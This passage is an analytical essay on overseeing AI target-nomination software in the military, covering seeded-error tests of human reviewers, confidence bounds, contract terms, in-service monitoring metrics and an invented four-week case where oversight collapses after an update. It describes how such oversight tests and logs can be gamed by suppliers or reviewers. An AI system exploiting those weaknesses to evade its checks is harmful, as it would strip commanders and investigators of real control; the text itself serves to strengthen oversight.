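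This conversion is a good start, but a supplier could meet the requirement as worded by showing that the system recognises the symbol in one clear photograph of a hospital roof. A tester also needs to know how often the system must recognise the symbol, from what angle and through how much smoke. The requirement for human approval needs the same kind of detail. The next table makes the army's requirement specific enough that a supplier could fail it. The figures are invented, and a real force would set its own after trials.

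| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Nominations of fixed buildings |
| Users | Reviewers from the units that will use the system, after the normal training course |
| Workload | Three nominations an hour for each reviewer, throughout an eight-hour shift |
| Minimum review time | 15 minutes before the software accepts an approval; a reviewer may reject at any time |
| Errors caught | At least 80 percent of seeded errors, shown with 95 percent confidence |
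| Correct nominations rejected | No more than 10 percent |
| Stop condition | New nominations wait when a reviewer's queue is full, and the commander suspends use if a later test misses either limit |

Each line closes a loophole in the others. Without the specified workload, a supplier could test reviewers who have a whole afternoon for each file. Reviewers could also catch every error by rejecting every nomination if there were no limit on rejecting correct ones. The minimum time stops a reviewer from approving a nomination in 20 seconds, but the requirement also needs a catch rate because she could wait out the time without reading the file.

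When the army sets a required catch rate, it also accepts some harm. If 5 percent of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those, they will still approve 10 wrong nominations for every 1,000 they review. The commander should see that number before anyone writes an 80 percent catch rate into the requirement.

American programmes often state a requirement at two levels. The threshold is what the system must achieve, and the objective is what the buyer would like if money allows. For the catch rate, the army might set a threshold of 80 percent and an objective of 90 percent. Stumborg and colleagues point out that any risk a programme manager leaves unaddressed passes to the commander who receives the system. If a manager short of money sets the catch rate only as an objective, with no threshold, the commander may receive a system whose errors reviewers can't catch, and the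 reviewer may later take the blame.

A supplier can fairly object that it doesn't control the army's reviewers. It can show a photograph's date on the screen, but it can't hire staff or make sure they are rested. The contract should therefore require the supplier to prove the catch rate under the stated conditions, and make the army responsible for maintaining those conditions afterwards.

If reviewers fail the test, giving it to a comparable group without the software's recommendations can show who should fix the problem. If that group catches many more errors, the software is misleading reviewers and the supplier should change it. If the group does no better, the cause is more likely to be the reviewers' training, the time they had or the evidence they were given.

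### How to run a seeded-error test

To test the requirement, the army could assemble 1,200 files, 60 of them with a seeded error. One file in twenty would then be wrong, which should roughly match the software's error rate in real use. Ten reviewers who each handle three files an hour could finish the set in five eight-hour days.

The errors should be of several kinds, because reviewers may be good at catching one kind but often miss another. The 60 could include 15 buildings whose use has changed since the photograph, 15 with the coordinates of the house next door, 15 whose two confirmations come from the same source, and 15 beside a school that the software left off the map. Testers should base the errors on real mistakes where they can, since invented ones are often cruder and easier to spot.

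Testers should also note which errors left no sign in the file. Each still counts as a miss, because the strike would go ahead, but only better data can fix it.

Reviewers may be told that they are being tested, but not which files are false or how many. Staff sitting beside them should not know either, because a glance or a pause can give the answer away. The supplier should not see the files beforehand, or it could adjust the software to flag those particular mistakes.

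The 1,140 correct files measure how often reviewers reject sound nominations. Specialists have to check these files independently of the software, and should recheck any that reviewers reject, because the reviewer may have found a real error that the testers missed.

Seeded files must never reach a live weapon, so the safest place for them is an exercise with no connection to one. A unit that later plants them in its daily work needs an automatic block on any strike against a seeded target, and should test the block before planting any files.

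Even a careful test covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, so reviewers who catch every outdated photograph may still miss a mistake nobody has seen before.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that reviewers catch all 60 errors. If they miss each error with probability *m*, and the errors are independent, the chance that they catch all *n* of them is

*(1 − m)ⁿ*

The 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives

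*m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The shortcut is slightly too pessimistic for small tests.

| Seeded errors, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | Shortcut 3/n | Test length at one error in 20 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 20% | Just over 1 day |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 2.5 days |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 5 days |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | About 8 days |
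| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 25 days |

If reviewers catch all 60 errors, the army can be fairly confident that they would miss fewer than about 5 percent of such errors. It knows much less about each kind of error, because there are only 15 of each. Reviewers who catch all 15 wrong sets of coordinates could still have a miss rate of 18 percent for that kind of error.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If ten reviewers each catch the same six errors, the army has 60 catches but evidence about only six errors, all of which may have been easy to catch. Sixty copies of the same mistake in different files have a similar weakness, because they test reviewers on only one kind of mistake.

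Testers could save time by putting errors in half the files, because the test would then need only 120 files and take half a day. But people miss more errors when errors are rare, as the radiologists did with cancers, so the shorter test would probably overstate how well the reviewers catch errors.

Few groups of reviewers will catch every seeded error, and they can meet the requirement without doing so. To show with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least 80 percent, they must catch 54 of the 60, or 90 percent, because a group whose true rate is below 80 percent could still score 80 percent by luck. With that pass mark, reviewers who catch 90 percent on average would fail about 39 percent of the time. With 100 seeded errors they would need to catch 87, and the same reviewers would fail only about 12 percent of the time, so a supplier with a good product has a reason to want the longer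 test.

### Contract terms

A requirement binds the supplier once it is in the contract. According to Stumborg and colleagues, a supplier that does not meet a written requirement generally does not get paid. The contracting phase also determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for which failures, as Goussac and Boulanin note. For the target-nomination software, the most important terms would cover the following:

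- **Tests.** Payment depends on a seeded-error test that the army or an independent body runs, with files the supplier has never seen.
- **Updates.** The supplier may not install a new version until it has met the same standard, and the army may go back to the old one.
- **Disclosure.** The supplier reports the errors it knows about, including any it discovers after the sale, and hands over the documents that lawyers need to review the weapon.
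- **Records.** The army can rerun old versions on old data without the supplier's permission.
- **Remedies.** The supplier repairs faults at its own expense within a set time, and the army may suspend payment until reviewers pass again.

American guidance supports several of these terms. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for standard contract language on independent testing, monitoring, and remedies when a system cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles. A 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI recommends that agencies control their own test data and set standards for new versions, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026). But the memorandum is general federal guidance, so a programme office should check whether it applies to a targeting system.

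The army also needs people who can run the tests. Goussac and Boulanin argue that a state can't simply accept a supplier's assurances and must have its own experts or a trusted outside evaluator. In November 2025 Britain began piloting the AI Model Arena, a platform that compares models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. That could expose exaggerated claims before a purchase. But these benchmarks measure the model, so a good score doesn't show that a reviewer would notice its remaining errors.

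### Published checklists and toolkits

The existing instruments in the next table help buyers decide what to ask, but buyers still have to decide how good an answer must be.

| Instrument | What it offers a buyer | What it leaves to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Stumborg and colleagues, 2021 | 565 questions in 13 categories | Which questions matter most, and most pass marks |
| UK directive JSP 936, 2024 | A duty to set out where people are involved and who answers for each factor | How well those people must perform |
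| IEEE lifecycle framework, 2024 | Nine stages at which people make decisions about a system | A pass mark for each stage |
| US responsible-AI toolkit, 2023 | Help in applying the Pentagon's ethical principles | Making that help a condition of purchase |
| AutoPractices toolkit, 2026 | Practices for each of the nine stages | Numbers and contract wording |

To develop the 565 questions, Stumborg and colleagues read almost 200 documents by military planners, academics, governments and campaigners against autonomous weapons. They collected 4,641 concerns, removed duplicates and sorted the rest into categories such as command and control, human-machine teaming and the adequacy of testing. Specialists in the US defence department then commented on the list.

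The team chose not to rank the questions, because their importance depends on the operation. Ranking them by how often each concern appeared would also have misled buyers. For example, a soldier's life may depend on whether a system can recognise an act of surrender, but only two documents mentioned this.

Two of the team's filters limit the list's usefulness for oversight. One removed concerns that autonomy did not introduce, which could exclude the risk of a commander ignoring sound objections, since commanders did that long before AI. The other removed concerns that nobody could measure or test, which makes the list more practical but could leave out serious risks.

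Most of the remaining questions have yes-or-no answers, and a "no" does not disqualify a system. One is whether the system can alert its operator to a malfunction. If it can't, the commander must reduce the risk or accept it. That flexibility suits a list that covers everything from weapons to payroll software for sailors, but a hurried buyer could accept every risk and still claim to have used the list.

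A research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering body, published a framework that divides the lifecycle of a military AI system into nine stages, from before development to retirement. Procurement is the third, though the stages can overlap. The AutoPractices Project used these stages and asked its contributors what people should do at each. Its toolkit has 11 practices for the stage before development, eight for testing and only three for procurement. The procurement practices are to monitor whether the purchased system works as intended, to apply the risk limits set earlier, and to ask future users how much human intervention they need.

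The last of these could change a purchase, because a reviewer may notice within a minute that a rejection form is too long. The more demanding advice on testing is that governments should use independent audits, not trust sellers' claims, and not rely only on earlier test results, even from allies. An ally's reviewers may have had more time or better training, so their catch rate is weak evidence of the buyer's own.

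**The US toolkit.** The Pentagon's 2022 strategy called for an acquisition toolkit with evaluation criteria, guidance for industry and standard contract language. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued a Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023. In November 2025, Lugo and Davis listed it as supplementary guidance that programme offices may use. Its current status is less clear. In January 2026 the head of the department ordered faster adoption of AI, and Goussac and Boulanin say it remains unclear how the responsible-AI guidance works with the shorter timetables. A buyer should confirm that the toolkit is still current before citing it in a contract.

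### A study of the American software pathway

Lugo and Davis examined whether US rules for buying military software give programme offices guidance on AI. The Software Acquisition Pathway is the Pentagon's main route for such purchases. It has a planning phase, in which the office writes its strategies for testing, security and support, and an execution phase of rapid development and delivery.

They used an invented purchase rather than a real one, for a system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. They took it through the planning phase and checked the pathway and its supporting documents for instructions to the office on data, testing, cybersecurity, later updates and human oversight. They then did the same for an invented purchase of ordinary software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Any gap that appeared only for the targeting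 system was probably due to the AI rather than to the pathway in general.

They rated the guidance on each subject as explicit, partial or absent. The guidance on testing was rated explicit, but only because they counted supplementary guidance on AI as well as the core rules. The guidance on the other four subjects, including human oversight, was rated partial.

The office could find principles for human oversight, covering accountability and the ability to override a system. But the pathway requires neither an oversight plan nor a review to confirm, before development begins, that people can control the system. The flight planner needed neither, because a person can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather. The operator of the targeting system, however, has to judge uncertain recommendations and notice when conditions have changed.

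One of the study's two authors, who has worked in defence acquisition, made all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. The ratings are based on documents and two invented systems, so they don't show what happens in real purchases, where an office could fill the gaps itself or ignore even explicit guidance. Still, other readers can check for themselves that the rules lack the review, and this finding doesn't depend much on where one draws the line between partial and explicit.

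The uneven ratings also suggest that an office could follow all the guidance and test its model thoroughly, yet never find out whether anyone can overrule it. Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway, with required content on oversight and a review to check it. The results of a seeded-error test would suit that review. Until such a branch exists, the office has to know for itself what to ask about oversight.

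### Box-ticking and delay

The AutoPractices Project shares critics' concern that staff will fill in checklists to get a project approved. In its toolkit, the project tells testers to use precise measures in varied scenarios rather than merely follow a checklist, because personnel may treat legal and ethical frameworks as a means to get the system delivered. A long list makes this more likely. Answering all 565 questions would take 94 hours even at ten minutes each, but somebody in a hurry could tick them all in an hour.

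Measured results are harder to fake than ticked boxes. Anyone can answer yes to "Are reviewers able to detect errors?", whereas a seeded-error test measures how many they miss. But people can game tests too. A supplier may design its product around the errors it expects, and reviewers may learn to recognise a seeded file. If promotions depend on the score, a unit may send its best reviewers to the test, so the score won't show how tired reviewers perform on the night shift. Using new errors for each test, choosing reviewers at random and bringing in testers from outside the programme all make gaming harder. These measures don't help if the force buys the system despite a bad result, so somebody needs the power to stop the purchase.

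The objection about delay is more serious, because people can also die when a useful system arrives late. If an army waits a year for a perfect test of an interceptor, incoming drones will kill people in the meantime. In Ukraine, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the other side adapts. Representatives of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms work to timelines of weeks or months.

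A seeded-error test takes only five days of reviewers' time, though. The Pentagon allowed 18 to 24 months for Replicator, an accelerated programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and Britain now limits digital programmes to three years. Writing realistic errors and checking more than a thousand correct files will take longer than the test itself, but staff can do that while the supplier is still building the product. They can also reuse some of the work.

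Frequent updates are a harder problem, since an army can't run a five-day test for software that changes every week. It could run each new version on a fixed set of old cases, which needs no reviewers, and repeat the full test if the software's errors become more common or change in kind. It should also repeat the full test at regular intervals, because small changes can add up.

A force that can't wait could start with 30 seeded errors, accept the weaker result, and limit the system to targets such as isolated depots until it has tested more. Goussac and Boulanin observe that states under acute pressure may knowingly accept such trade-offs. The acceptance certificate should then list each unanswered question, name the officer who accepted the risk, and give a date when permission to use the system ends, because otherwise a temporary exception can last as long as the system does.

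## Checking oversight during and after military use

An acceptance test measures how a system and its reviewers performed in one week. A year later, the unit may have the same written procedure but much weaker oversight.

### How oversight weakens in service

An offensive can double the number of nominations overnight. If reviewers serve two-year tours that end at different times, about half of those who took the test will also have moved to other posts after a year. Those who stay get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned, so they should regularly work through some files without the software.

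Updates are harder to judge, because reviewers can end up approving more errors from a more accurate model. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of obvious errors, such as a label on the wrong building, and 20 percent of subtle ones, such as a building that has changed its use. The old version makes 80 obvious and 20 subtle errors in 1,000 nominations, and reviewers catch 68 and miss 32. The new version makes 10 obvious and 50 subtle errors, which raises accuracy from 90 to 94 percent, but reviewers catch only 18 and miss 42.

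After the Minab strike, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Some help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. No public test shows whether reviewers now catch more stale records, or look less carefully because they expect Maven to find those records. A system can also change without an announced update. The AutoPractices Project says models may go through "tiny AI lifecycles" in the field as they train on newly collected data, and that users should track and evaluate those changes.

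Users can also start using a tool for work that nobody assessed. For example, a unit that bought software to find parked artillery may start using it to find pickup trucks because the software has that option. Staff may also rely on a tool for something its supplier never promised. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts, who said it is not uncommon for users of tools such as Maven to develop an understanding that differs from the contract.

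### Before an operation

The commander first compares the planned operation with the test. Suppose the unit tested its software in farmland in summer, on parked artillery, with two-day-old imagery, four reviewers on duty and a reliable radio link. It now plans to fight in a town in winter, with pickup trucks on the target list, week-old imagery, two reviewers at night and some jamming. For each difference, the commander can order a new test, narrow the use or accept the risk in writing. He can take the trucks off the target list and add night reviewers within a day, but he may be unable to get newer imagery.

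Stumborg and colleagues intended their 565 questions for buyers and also as a checklist for commanders before operations. One question is whether the approval documents state the conditions under which the approval lapses. Another is whether users receive a list of the changes that require a new test. Without those documents, a commander has to guess which differences matter. Stumborg and colleagues also warn that a long or wide-ranging mission can invalidate an assessment made at the start, so the commander may need to repeat the comparison.

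The public evidence on American practice covers checks on targets, not on reviewers. US doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone carried it out before the strikes on Iran. Review by civilian-harm specialists had become routine but was not mandatory. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials attributed its absence at Minab partly to a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Leaders can easily drop an optional check when they shorten the schedule, which is also when mistakes become more likely.

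Central Command has since strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. No armed force appears to have published a procedure for comparing the conditions of an operation with those in which a system's reviewers were tested.

### During an operation

Staff can track review time per case, overrides, the reasons reviewers give, the backlog, and how often two reviewers disagree when they judge the same file separately. Most of this information comes from the software's logs. Any of these measures can appear to improve while oversight gets worse.

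| Change | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time falls | Evidence is easier to open | Reviewers skip the evidence | Check which images and documents they opened |
| Overrides fall | The model has improved | Reviewers are tired or afraid to refuse | Have specialists re-examine approved files |
| Reasons become alike | The targets are alike | Reviewers paste the reasons in | Compare each reason with its file |
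| Backlog disappears | More reviewers are on duty | Each check is shorter | Add up the total time spent reviewing |
| Reviewers disagree less | The cases are clearer | Both follow the same label | Repeat with the label hidden |

Staff should count the reviews that fall below the tested minimum as well as tracking the average, because an average can hide very short reviews. For example, reviews of 10 seconds, 15 seconds, 4 minutes, 9 minutes and 12 minutes have a median of 4 minutes, although two of the five were too short for anyone to read much. Whoever monitors these figures shouldn't be judged by the number of targets. Armed forces do not appear to publish such figures for any targeting system, so outsiders can't compare one unit with another.

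### Four weeks in one unit

In an invented case, software nominates vehicles near a front line as targets, and a targeting cell reviews the nominations. In week 1, independent specialists find that 10 percent of the nominations are wrong and that reviewers catch 70 percent of those errors. An enemy offensive begins in week 2. At the start of week 4, the supplier installs a new version of the software.

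| Week | Nominations | Median review time | Overrides | Files waiting at week's end | Paired reviewers who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 4 minutes | 8% | 5 | 7% |
| 2 | 800 | 3 minutes | 7% | 30 | 7% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2 minutes | 5% | 80 | 6% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1 minute | 1% | 0 | 2% |

Week 4 would look excellent on a briefing slide. The cell is handling twice the work, the backlog is gone, and reviewers almost always agree with the software and with each other.

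Some of the movement could be chance. If the true override rate is 8 percent, the rate in a week with 600 files will usually fall between 6 and 10 percent, so the 7 percent in week 2 means little. But 5 percent of 1,200 files is too low to be chance, so by the end of week 3 the commander had reason to look into the overrides.

The extra work doesn't explain week 4 either. Multiplying the files by the median time gives a rough total of 40 hours of reviewing in each of the first three weeks. Reviewers were spreading the same hours over more files, which is how two minutes per file came about. In week 4 the total fell to about 20 hours, although the number of files stayed the same. Something else had changed, and the commander has several explanations to test:

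- **The new version is better.** Specialists re-examine 200 random approvals from week 4, using evidence the software did not supply. If only about two are wrong, the fall in overrides is good news.
- **The targets are easier.** Staff compare the override rate for each type of vehicle. If reviewers always reject more trucks than tanks, a week with more tanks will have fewer overrides even though nobody is reviewing differently.
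- **Reviewers are tired or have other duties.** Staff check the duty roster, and compare the first and last hours of each shift.
- **Somebody has discouraged refusals.** An interviewer from outside the unit asks the reviewers in private.
- **The screen or the clock has changed.** The new version may start timing later, stop counting "return for more work" as an override, or make the evidence harder to find.

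If the supplier had first installed the new version on half the screens, these explanations would have been easier to tell apart, because both versions would have been in use during the same offensive.

Suppose the specialists find 18 wrong files among the 200, or 9 percent. At week 1's rate, they would have found six or seven. Nine percent of this week's 1,188 approvals is about 107 wrong approvals, compared with 18 in week 1, though with sampling error the number could be anywhere from about 70 to 160. Even if all 12 overrides were justified, the model made about 119 errors in 1,200 nominations, which is still 10 percent. So the model is no better than before, and the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 70 percent to about 10 percent at most. The logs then show that the new version put the photographs behind a tab, and that hurried reviewers had stopped opening it.

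### When to slow down, add reviewers or stop

At half an hour per file, re-examining 200 approvals takes 100 hours of specialists' time. The commander needs to act before the result arrives.

**Output should be reduced** when reviews become shorter than the tested time and nobody has shown that shorter reviews are safe. In this case, that happened in week 2. Limiting the software to 600 nominations a week would restore the tested workload, but it would also let some real targets go. The commander could make an exception for vehicles that are about to fire. The AutoPractices Project calls a deliberately slower tempo "tactical patience" and lists it alongside manual override, deactivation and review by several operators.

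**Adding reviewers** helps when the existing ones catch errors if they have enough time. Reviewing 1,200 files a week at four minutes each takes 80 hours, which is 40 more than the cell has. That gap equals one full-time reviewer's hours, but the cell would need more than one because nobody can read files all day and nominations arrive in bunches. New reviewers also need the same training and test as the others. In week 4, more reviewers would not have solved the problem until someone made the photographs visible again.

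**Use should be suspended** when reviewers miss errors even with enough time, when nobody can establish what they saw, or when a wrongful strike exposes a fault that could affect other targets. Here the commander should withdraw the new version and return to the old one. Any approval from week 4 not yet acted on needs a fresh review.

The commander should set these limits before the operation. By week 4, with an offensive under way and a record number of targets approved, the commander could easily find reasons to carry on.

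In the opinion piece *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson criticises the Pentagon for speeding up strikes without a rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A complete halt could endanger troops who use the same platform to see incoming threats, and an enemy might make false claims to trigger one. A narrower rule could pause only the target nominations that share the suspect database, target type or software version. After Minab, that might have meant pausing strikes on every building whose record relied on imagery several years old until someone had looked at a new image.

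### Comparing decisions with outcomes

Investigators who wait for complaints will miss wrongful strikes that left no survivors or whose survivors don't know whom to tell. Even a complaint may achieve little. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, US forces attacked a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha. Two farm workers died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Shabibi reports that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Maven may have correctly detected the vehicle, in which case an investigator would need to find out why people took it for a threat.

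Official counts can also be low. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths from its operations in 2025, not counting strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in one campaign in Yemen that spring, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon may not accept those reports, so the gap doesn't prove that the official count is wrong. But a unit that learns only from confirmed cases will have few to learn from. In May 2026, the head of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation for the 13,629 munitions used against Iran.

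A random sample can find errors that nobody reported. Suppose 1,000 strikes led to no complaint, and investigators examine a random 100 and find that three hit the wrong target. That suggests about 30 such strikes among the 1,000, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 85. Investigators should also sample rejected nominations to find mistaken refusals. In both cases, they need evidence from outside the original file about who was at the location. If they can't get any, they should record the outcome as unknown, because counting it as a success would make the system look more accurate than it is.

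After an American drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, a thorough review established what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed, according to War on the Rocks. Such reviews need staff, but the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept that those who remain may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre has helped develop an AI assistant that reportedly shortened civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. One current defence official said a related Maven tool gives civilians a better layer of protection. Neither claim shows how often the software's assessments are right.

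### What the record must contain

On March 12, 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the Minab target. They were still waiting for an official explanation when Military Times published *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) on March 24. An investigator with a complete record of each decision could answer their question quickly.

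| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which other nominations may have the same fault |
| Data used, with collection dates | Whether the evidence was stale |
| The screen as the reviewer saw it | Whether she could have noticed the error |
| Options and contrary evidence withheld | What she had no chance to consider |
| Time spent and files opened | Whether she examined the evidence |
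| Decision, reason and post | Who decided, and on what grounds |

Stumborg and colleagues propose much of this for autonomous systems. Their log would include the software version and its training data, the commands received, the accountable operators and commanders, human and machine decisions, lost signals and damage assessments. Their list of data fields omits what the operator's screen showed, which options the software withheld and the operator's reasons for her decision. These omissions matter most for advisory software, where the person's decision is supposed to be the safeguard.

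Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want armed forces to keep a readable trace of the model's reasoning. That could give investigators a useful lead, but they would still need the data and a record of what the screen showed. No armed force appears to have published a full specification of what its targeting software records.

### Objections to keeping detailed logs

**Data volume** is manageable. If each file produces 20 screen images of one megabyte, 1,200 files a week take up 24 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Video takes much more space. One drone camera sending five megabits a second around the clock fills about 380 gigabytes a week, so a unit can keep every decision record but only the parts of the video that a reviewer relied on. Logs on weapons are harder to preserve because impact may destroy them. The AutoPractices Project compares these logs to the black boxes in airliners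 and suggests sending the data to remote storage, but jamming would block the transfer. The control station should at least keep its own copy of everything it sent and received.

**Secrecy** is a stronger objection. A full log could expose an informant or reveal to an enemy which false signals fool the software. That is a good reason to limit who reads it, but investigators can have the right clearance and still be outside the chain of command that ordered the strike. Aggregate figures such as error and override rates reveal much less, but an enemy who knew that reviewers were overloaded might flood them with decoys, so an armed force could reasonably delay publishing these figures by some months.

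**Fear of blame** can distort the data. A reviewer who thinks her superiors will use the log against her may leave a file open without reading it so that the log shows a six-minute review. Another may reject anything doubtful to avoid blame. To reduce this fear, commanders can base their weekly checks on figures for the whole cell and let only an investigator with a stated reason open one person's log. Complete immunity would go too far, since a log might show that someone approved a strike on people she knew to be civilians.

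An honest reviewer may also need the log to defend herself. If it shows that she had one minute per file and had to open a tab to see the photographs, investigators have reason to question whoever approved the new screen and the workload.
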